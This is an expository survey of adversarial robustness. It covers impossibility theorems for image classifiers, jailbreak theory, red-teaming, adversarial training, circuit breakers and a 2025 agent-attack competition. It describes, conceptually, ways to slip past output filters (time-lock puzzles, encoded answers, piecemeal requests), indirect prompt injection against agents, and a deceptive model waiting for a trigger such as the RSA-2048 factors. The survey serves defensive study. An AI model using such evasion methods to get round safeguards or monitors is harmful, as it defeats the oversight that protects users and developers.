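In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, keeping each altered point on its own sphere so that the right answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, PGD found a mistake at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

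Mistakes can be this rare and this close because of how a sphere's surface is distributed in many dimensions. A point on the inner sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever point one picks as the north pole, nearly all of the surface is therefore close to the equator. Suppose a classifier gets a share 1 − p of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps its mistakes furthest from other points puts them all in a cap around one pole. But there is so little surface near the pole that a cap covering 1% of the sphere has to reach down to about 0.10 above the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most roughly

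Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function that also appears in randomized smoothing. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10 and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. Networks of three different designs all came close to this limit.

The theorem covers any classifier that makes some mistakes, but a classifier can avoid all mistakes by comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. A simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, the same network made no mistakes in 20 million tests but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres robustly.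 Gilmer and colleagues concluded that robustness on this task requires a much lower error rate, not that it is impossible.

Real pictures are also not spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of the data but lay an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had mistakes only 1.3 away, so geometry and the error rate alone cannot explain how fragile digit networks are.

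Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved from spheres to a cube, which contains every possible picture with pixel values from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. They proved that the share of its pictures that are either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a misclassified point is at least

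1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Distance here is ℓ2 length, and U measures how tightly the pictures in the class cluster. If they fill the cube evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of them. But pictures that fill the cube evenly are noise, and real ones cluster. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10-sized pictures evenly filled a cube half as wide. U would then be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 18, ten times the length that the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel permits. The theorem is weaker still when the limit applies to each pixel separately. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing even if U is 1.

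Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that pictures with more pixels are inherently harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows with the size of the picture. They attributed the difficulty of CIFAR-10 to the complexity of its pictures instead. They called the question in their title "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures.

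*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that pictures come from a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and that the picture changes only gradually as the numbers change. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and no class contains more than half of the pictures, then a change of length 2L is enough to fool any classifier on at least 83% of pictures. This change is small compared with the picture if the generator uses many random numbers and L is low.

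They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using an actual image generator. For at least a quarter of images, a change of no more than 10% of the image's norm (its length as a vector of pixel values) should fool any classifier. For a quarter of images, a change of 0.2% fooled a network trained with PGD, and 0.02% fooled an ordinary network. The theoretical limit was about 50 times the robustness of the best network of the time, which left plenty of room for progress.

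Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, compare a dozen such results and acknowledge a gap between the theorems and practice. They still think the theorems offer a plausible high-level explanation for the weakness of today's classifiers, and want regulators to consider them before demanding "resilience" in general terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, is more doubtful and says the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

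### Accuracy that depends on fragile clues

Another argument is that robustness and accuracy conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial task in which each input has a label of +1 or −1. Each input contains one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many faint ones. Suppose there are 10,000 faint clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the label is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1. The sign of their sum gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can make the faint clues look exactly as if they came from the other label, while hardly changing the strong clue.

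Suppose an input's strong clue points to +1 and its faint clues point to −1. Without an attacker, the label is almost certainly −1, and this is one of the 5% of cases in which the strong clue is wrong. With an attacker, the label is probably +1. The classifier sees the same input either way, so it can be right in only one of the two situations. Because correct strong clues are 19 times as common as wrong ones, the theorem limits a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs to a robust accuracy of 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%, and with 96% it cannot exceed 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attacker.

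More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the task. The theorem cannot show whether classifying photographs resembles this task. Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have both risen since 2017, so the networks of that time were not at the limit of any such trade-off. But the most robust network still scores about six points lower on clean pictures than the best ordinary network, as one would expect from the argument.

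In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, including Tsipras and Mądry, reported evidence that real pictures contain fragile clues. They made tiny alterations to pictures so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and labelled the results "cat". They then trained a new network only on these altered pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that real cats share and people do not notice. The researchers called such patterns non-robust features.

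On this account, networks are vulnerable because ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, including patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. This would also explain why an attack on one network can work on another, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns. But it does not imply that vulnerability is permanent, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, though it also lowers accuracy somewhat. The experiment also does not show that every adversarial example works this way, since some may exploit errors in the network rather than real patterns in the data.

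### Too little data or too small a network

Other theorems concern the resources that robustness requires. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) considered two classes, each a round cloud of points with Gaussian noise. They set the noise level so that a single training example is enough to train a classifier to 99% accuracy. To learn a robust classifier, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with ε²√d, where ε is the attacker's limit per coordinate and d is the number of dimensions. For the same ε, a hundred times as many dimensions requires about ten times as many examples.

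They also proved that about this many examples are enough, so robustness is achievable in this task with more data. The number of extra examples needed also depends on the type of data. In a second artificial task, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and rounding each perturbed coordinate to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples. This fits the success of robust training on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

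Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network has to be. Suppose it has p parameters and learns from n examples in d dimensions, with some noise in the labels. If it fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change, must be at least about

√(nd/p).

A network with about n parameters can fit n training examples of d values each, but its output may then change about √d times as fast as necessary. To fit them smoothly, it needs about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. The relevant d may be much lower, though, because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

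Bubeck and Sellke estimated, in a passage they called "highly speculative", that robust ImageNet networks would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the networks used at the time. They suggested that robust networks might not exist yet simply because nobody had trained one large enough.

The law gives only a minimum size. It doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be smooth, or that a smooth network that fits its training examples will be robust on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke left the second problem open, and More, Das and colleagues are still working on it in *Does Order Matter* (2026). The law also assumes that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average, as they do on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that about n parameters may be enough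 for some data.

### How the predictions turned out

As the pessimists expected, nobody has built a classifier with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This is weak evidence for any particular theorem, because poor training methods would have led to the same result.

Xiao and colleagues certified 77.8% of the ImageNet pictures they tested at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so no mistake exists within that distance of those pictures. At small distances, this contradicts the strongest reading of the geometric argument, which was that nearly every picture must lie next to a mistake, whatever the classifier. The theorems never implied that mistakes must be this close, because they set no useful limit at that distance for data as clustered as photographs.

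Schmidt and colleagues made the most successful prediction. They suggested in 2018 that methods of the time might be unable to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 47% because the dataset was too small. Much of the later rise to about 75% came from extra training images. They had presented their theorem as describing a shortage of data, and the later gains showed that this was not a permanent barrier.

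The estimate by Bubeck and Sellke remains largely untested. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 all had fewer than 400 million parameters. Among these, a smaller network trained on more pictures beat a much larger one, so size was not the main obstacle there. This counts against the idea that larger networks alone would be enough, but it doesn't refute Bubeck and Sellke's law, which concerns how closely a network fits its training examples.

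### How much of the space a network accepts

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric explanation that depends on the network instead of the data, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was that confident. Most of the samples still looked like noise to people.

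They then measured in how many directions the samples varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance in one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the inputs in each class spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of the same class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. (The paper's opening illustration sets the 3,060 from one measure against the 20 from the other.)

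If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to it. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random point to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose from low to full. Salvatore and colleagues therefore predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural pictures. Samples were recognisable as animals only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes with especially low dimensions.

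The paper concludes that robustness is impossible unless these regions shrink to something like the human ones. A correlation cannot establish that, since adversarial training might improve robustness and reduce the dimension separately. Part of the correlation also comes from the sampling method. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny adjustment turns noise into a confident "cat", so the samples remain almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction. The measured dimension is therefore partly a measure of how easy the network is to fool. A better test would be to train networks specifically to have low-dimensional regions and see whether they resist attack. The paper is less pessimistic than the earlier theorems because training can change a network's regions but not the number of pixels in a picture.

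### The argument from human vision

People recognise the pictures that fool networks, which suggests that a robust image classifier is possible. A theorem that applies to every classifier also applies to the human visual system, so if people are robust, any such theorem that rules out robustness must rely on an assumption that natural pictures do not satisfy. Fawzi and colleagues drew this conclusion about their own result, writing that if it takes large changes to fool people, no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural pictures.

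Human robustness is less certain than it seems. PGD requires the classifier's gradient, and nobody can compute one for a human brain, so people have mostly faced attacks designed for networks, including in the labelling study where they scored about 90% on attacked pictures. This evidence shows that people resist adversarial examples made for other classifiers, but it doesn't rule out examples that would fool people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that changes designed to fool several networks at once also led people to make more mistakes when they saw each picture only briefly.

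People may also be less accurate because they are robust. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. And the existence of a robust classifier doesn't mean that current methods can find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a restricted type of learning algorithm can be unable to find a robust classifier efficiently, even when one exists and the data is sufficient to identify it.

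Human vision is therefore a good reason to doubt that small pixel changes must always defeat a classifier, but it is little help in predicting how soon anyone will build one that resists them. It is even less reassuring about language models. The success of fraud shows that words can mislead people, so human judgment doesn't demonstrate that a system could withstand every possible prompt.

### Theorems about language models

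The main impossibility results for language models don't use distances between inputs. In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues treated a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. Training may make the bad component's weight very small, but unless the weight is zero, a long enough prompt can bring the bad behaviour back. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad component raises its weight by Bayes's rule. Suppose the weight starts at one in a million and each sentence is four times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After ten sentences the two components have about equal weight, and after 15 the bad one has about 99.9% of it.

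This result suggests that making a behaviour rare is not enough to prevent it. But that conclusion depends on a real model acting like such a mixture, with two components that are easy enough to tell apart. If they are hard to tell apart, the necessary prompt may be too long for the model's context window. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards outside the model or how hard it is to find such a prompt.

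David Glukhov and colleagues examined one such safeguard, the filtering of outputs, also in 2023. They argued that no general procedure can decide whether an output is harmful, because the output might be a computer program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. A capable model could also encode its answer so that only the user can read it, and a user could ask for harmless-looking pieces and combine them later. A filter could avoid the first two problems by blocking everything it can't verify, but it would then block many legitimate answers. The third is harder to solve, because each piece may be acceptable by itself. Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating misuse as a computer security problem, which includes controlling who has access to what.

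In 2025 Sarah Ball and colleagues used cryptography to show that a filter can fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cannot be solved without a certain amount of computation. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and make the prompt look like an ordinary one. The model has enough computing power to recover the request, but the filter does not. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient filter can tell these prompts from harmless ones.

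The result matters in practice because developers want filters that are much cheaper to run than the model. But Ball and colleagues proved only that some models have this weakness, and the attack works only if the model solves the puzzle and acts on the result. The theorem about prompts also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, or to one that reads the model's intermediate steps as it solves the puzzle. Either kind of filter would make the service more expensive to run.

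## Adversarial training and red-teaming of language models

Most early safety work on language models relied on repeating two steps until failures are rare. In the first, called red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model behave badly. In the second, the developer trains the model on those inputs. This method does not require a theory of why models fail. Some hoped that a strong enough version of it would eliminate catastrophic failures.

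### Christiano's proposals for the worst case

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, described how one might train AI systems that "never fail too badly", even on inputs unlike any in their training. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might be impossible for systems built with ordinary machine learning.

Christiano thought it might be possible to avoid "malign" failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He considered them less likely than "benign" failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, perhaps in a way that helps an outside attacker. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Most jailbreaks are benign in this sense, because the model is doing what an attacker wants, so the record on jailbreaks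 is only indirect evidence about whether malign failures can be avoided.

Christiano suggested formal verification, inspection of a model's internal workings, and adversarial training. In his version of adversarial training, an adversary searches for any input that would cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model on whatever it finds. Once the adversary finds nothing more, the hope is that no such inputs remain. He worried mainly that some failures would be too hard to find. If the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, the 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. The world is far more varied than any training process, so it could still produce the 30th.

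He therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's task easier. The adversary could use interpretability tools, get help from a more capable overseer, or alter the model's internal computation directly. Such alterations need limits, because an adversary that can change anything inside a model can always make it fail.

Christiano developed the idea in a second essay in January 2019. Evan Hubinger, who worked on it at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, explained and extended it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The aim is a model that behaves "acceptably" on every input. This is a lower bar than behaving well, because an honest mistake is acceptable. Christiano wanted a definition of acceptable behaviour under which people could be happy with any model that always behaved acceptably and did well on average, and under which requiring acceptable behaviour would not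 make a hard task much harder.

A model might behave unacceptably only on inputs the adversary cannot produce. Christiano's example was an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody had factored. A deceptive model could wait for the factors to appear as a sign that training was over. The model could check them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them first. Christiano proposed letting the adversary supply a description of the input, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer would then judge how the model would behave on an input matching the description.

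Hubinger also considered how much reassurance a clean training record gives. Suppose that a model has behaved acceptably on m occasions in training and will face n more in use, all drawn at random from the same distribution. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in use is

n / (m + n + 1).

If a model goes through a million training occasions without a failure, the risk of at least one failure is about 0.1% over a thousand occasions in use and about 50% over a million. This calculation does not apply to a model that can tell use from training, as in the RSA-2048 example.

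Christiano thought all of these approaches were very difficult but saw no convincing reason why they must fail. He expressed a hope and proposed a research direction, without giving a date or probability.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Christiano also proposed an experiment to test how far adversarial training could go. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for catastrophes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they tried to build a system that would take three sentences of a story and add another without ever introducing a new physical injury.

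In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing the alignment problem into two parts. The first is judging whether an advanced system's actions are good, which people may be unable to do, and the second is preventing rare catastrophes. The story task mostly set the first part aside, because ordinary readers can usually recognise an injury.

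Ziegler and colleagues built a system in which one language model wrote candidate sentences and a smaller one, the classifier, estimated the probability that each described an injury. If the probability exceeded a set threshold, the system rejected the sentence and generated another. The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on the results of each.

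1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

In a test on ordinary inputs, labellers found injuries in 2,447 of 100,033 new excerpts. The final classifier missed only two of these, but so did the original classifier, which had no adversarial training. The reliability came from a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury and excluded about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This hardly affected story quality, because the system could always write another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close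 to useless, so the result may not carry over to other tasks, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged.

Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

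Without the tool, the time rose by a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten failures per classifier.

### How much a doubling is worth

When Redwood announced the results online, one reader objected that doubling the time needed to find a failure was a small improvement. The reader had hoped for many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find failures at all, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ten doublings would have raised the time from 13 minutes to about nine days of continuous work. A member of the team replied that the classifier was still robust by the standards of machine learning, and guessed that finding a clear failure without the tool would take at least several hours. The team member added that the classifier was small and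 had been trained on only about 4,900 attacks written with the tool.

Redwood Research soon concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project had fallen "well short" of its target, a system with no failures that anyone could find, and that the first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures on random inputs. Using the tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character plainly dies a violent death, and the classifier let it through because it put the chance of injury at 0.10%.

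Follow-up tests suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-written attacks as safe. Redwood Research gave several reasons. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier had seldom trained on blatant ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise features specific to these attacks. In that case, the gain against other attackers is smaller than even the doubling suggests. Similarly, training on one-step attacks gave image classifiers little protection against multi-step ones.

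The team blamed these choices for much of the failure and remained optimistic about adversarial training. It also thought the task was a poor model of the catastrophes that worried it most. The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, while an AI system would need considerable skill to hack into its own data centre and deceive its operators. A system that capable could avoid the catastrophe by not attempting it. This is close to Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, and the experiment provides more evidence about benign ones. That evidence is discouraging, because a well-motivated team with a narrow task and full control of the system still left failures that a person could find in under an hour.

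### Red-teaming and refusal training

Chatbot developers had a less ambitious aim than eliminating every failure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) described how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Workers talked to a model and tried to make it say something harmful. At each turn they saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic trained another model to predict these choices and used its scores as a measure of harmlessness.

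The team used the scores for rejection sampling, in which the model wrote 16 answers and the system showed only the two scored as least harmful. They also used them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the model itself to earn better scores. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but often because they were evasive. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones. A simpler measure, showing the model sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, gave no significant protection. Earlier tests had suggested that it worked well, but they used fixed questions that did not adapt to the model and so, as with image defences, overstated the protection.

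Refusal training became the usual safeguard built into a model. Developers collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals and train the model to prefer the refusal to a harmful answer. Red-teamers find new requests that get past the safeguard, and developers add them to the next round of training.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks on language models could be automated. Their program used the gradients of models with public weights to search for a string of characters that made a model comply with a harmful request. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. Szegedy and colleagues had found ten years earlier that adversarial images could transfer between models in the same way.

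As with image classifiers, training a language model on such attacks protected it less well against other kinds. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, that a team including Zou and Phan had earlier trained against the automated search. The search succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests against this model and 88.7% against an ordinary Mistral model. When a language model reworded the requests instead, the success rates were 59.9% and 69.5%. The comparison is rough because the two models had different earlier training. The model trained against the search also scored lower on a test of conversational ability, at 6.0 compared with 7.6.

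### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) thought refusal training is fragile because it suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. They cited a comparison of such training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact, so any attack that gets past the wrapper can use them.

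The method attacks the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt as it passes through the network. The function f is the part of the network that turns a prompt x into activations, and g is the part that turns activations into an answer. The loss L is high when the model assigns a given answer a low probability. Training alternates between two steps.

1. The adversary looks for a small change δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), so that the model becomes more likely to give the harmful answer.
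2. The developer keeps δ in place and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

Sheshadri and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to find δ, a change to the model's activations, and applied it at four layers with a cap on its size at each. The search is quick because activations, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Christiano had suggested in 2018 that an adversary might control part of a model's internal computation, and he said it would need a limit of this kind.

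They combined the method with refusal training and similar attacks on the model's input layer. On Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, attacks that reworded requests succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. Attacks that supplied the opening of the model's answer succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5%. The score on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the method matched or beat training on automated text attacks on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

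These are good results for so little computation, but the test used standard attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found it relatively difficult to jailbreak the hardened Llama 3 model by hand, but they succeeded.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method on backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Earlier work had found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor. Attacking activations does not require guessing the trigger, so the method could help with cases like Christiano's RSA-2048 example. They reported that it removed backdoors much better than a standard training method, even without knowledge of the trigger. But researchers had planted these backdoors, and a deceptive model that had developed its own trigger might be harder to correct.

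### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues made a bolder claim for their own method, circuit breakers. They argued that developers do not need to anticipate attacks. Whatever wording an attacker uses, the model must represent the harmful answer internally before writing it, so training can target that representation directly.

The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, using a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations. On harmful text, it pushes the new model's activations towards a right angle to the original's, so that they no longer resemble the ones that produced the harmful answer. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to the original's. The loss is

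a × max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)) + b × ‖s_old − s_new‖.

Here r_old and r_new are the two models' activations on harmful text, and s_old and s_new are their activations on ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During training, a falls to half its starting value while b rises from zero to the same level, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting harmful answers toward preserving useful ones. If an attack later gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the model should produce nonsense or stop.

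The average success rate on Llama 3 8B across ten tests, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and conversational ability was almost unchanged. A further modified version reached 0.8%. Zou and colleagues called the approach "attack-agnostic" and a significant step towards reliable safeguards, but they said only that it increased the chances that people "may ultimately be able to" deploy robust systems.

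A re-test within weeks undermined part of this. Zou and colleagues had reported a 9.6% success rate on Llama 3 8B for one of the nine attacks, which directly altered the numerical form of the prompt and produced inputs that match no actual text. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this attack and reached 100%. Schwinn considered the original result another case of the over-optimistic testing already seen with image defences.

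The re-test refutes the strong version of the argument, in which the defence works whatever the attack, because the model could still produce harmful answers and a better search found them. It does not show that circuit breakers fail against ordinary users, since an attacker needs the model's weights to alter its input as the re-test did. Zou and colleagues had already called the attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepted that the finding might not transfer to realistic attacks. Rando and colleagues also cite attacks by people and by other researchers that got past methods of this kind, and compare these methods to the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

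### A public competition in 2025

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for a $171,800 prize pool by trying to make AI agents break their rules. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, and the results appeared in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The contestants attacked 22 leading models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without knowing which model they faced. A few of the models were not yet public.

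The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which an agent had explicit rules and simulated tools, such as access to medical records or a shopping account. A contestant might have to make the agent reveal another patient's records or buy something for a customer too young to own it. Some attacks came directly from the user, while indirect attacks hid instructions in material the agent read. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and human experts heard appeals.

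The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. The organisers also reported success rates per user session, which are higher because a session can contain several attempts.

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
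| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The overall rate was 12.7%. Robustness varied a good deal among models, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust, but contestants got every model to commit every kind of violation they tested.

Many of the successful attacks could be reused. The organisers selected 4,700 of them and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on others. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of successful attacks, rather than one starting from scratch.

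The contest had no account bans or human monitoring, which a real attacker might face, and the simulated tools could do no harm. Many of its rules also concerned ordinary business risks, and a developer might train a model more heavily to refuse help with weapons. Still, the models came from companies that had been red-teaming and retraining their models for years. That training had made each attempt unlikely to succeed, but an attacker who kept trying could usually expect to succeed eventually.

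### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, think the field may not be able to tell whether it is improving. They first circulated their argument in 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They apply it to jailbreaks and five other problems, and claim that each is harder to define, solve or evaluate than the older problem of small changes to images.

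Robustness is hard to define for language models, starting with what counts as an attack. Someone can get a model to output harmful text by asking it to repeat that text, but this reveals no new weakness. Attackers can also do more than before. An attacker on an image classifier had to leave the classifier working, because anyone can ruin a model's accuracy by retraining it. Someone who wants harmful information from a language model can retrain it or remove parts of it, and doesn't care whether it still works for anything else.

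The problem is harder to solve partly because automated attacks on text are inefficient. They usually optimize for an easily measured target, such as an answer that opens with agreement, and Rando and colleagues describe them as close to random search. People often do better with role-play or persuasion. A developer who trains on known attacks therefore has no counterpart to PGD, which gave image researchers some confidence that they were training against nearly the worst case.

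Evaluations can also be unreliable. Some automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers the judge would have marked as harmful. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

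The main argument against this pessimism is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true. The 2024 results support it, since latent adversarial training and circuit breakers both cut the success of standard attacks severalfold. The low attack success rates in the 2026 *AgentDyn* benchmark also support it, though the benchmark differs too much from the 2025 competition for a direct comparison.

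Rando and colleagues reply that models have improved on average but hardly at all in the worst case, since most still produce harmful answers under attack. Their title, which denies "any progress", goes too far if the aim is to make attacks harder. A model that fails on one attempt in 50 instead of one in five takes an attacker more time to break and gives a monitoring system more chances to detect the attack, though an attacker who can keep trying will still succeed. A falling success rate therefore supports the original expectation that red-teaming would make failures rarer, but offers little support for the hope that it would eliminate them.

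Rando and colleagues want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on smaller, well-defined problems, such as jailbreaks that may add only a fixed number of words to a request. Such a limit would let researchers compare defences fairly and measure progress from year to year. Image researchers accepted a similar trade-off when they limited the size of an attacker's changes to ε, and Gilmer and colleagues had found by 2018 that success within that limit did not seem to help outside it. Rando and colleagues accept that solving these smaller problems might not solve the larger one, but they see little hope of solving it if researchers cannot solve even these.

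## The expectation that more capable models would be more robust

Adversarial training is a deliberate effort to make models robust, but some people expected robustness to come without special effort as models improved. The 2023 FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that the AI safety community had often assumed this. The assumption can mean that scale (larger models, more data or more computation) makes models robust by itself, that scale makes defensive training more efficient, or that defenders gain more from extra computation than attackers do. These claims need different evidence, and the evidence supports some more than others.

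### Vulnerability as a sign of poor understanding

A network that calls a dog an ostrich after a change to the image that nobody can see has evidently not learned what makes something a dog. It relies on fragile patterns like those that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. A model should need to learn concepts like "dog" to do well on a wide range of tasks, so better models should rely less on such patterns. A model that understood pictures as well as people do should be about as hard to fool as people are.

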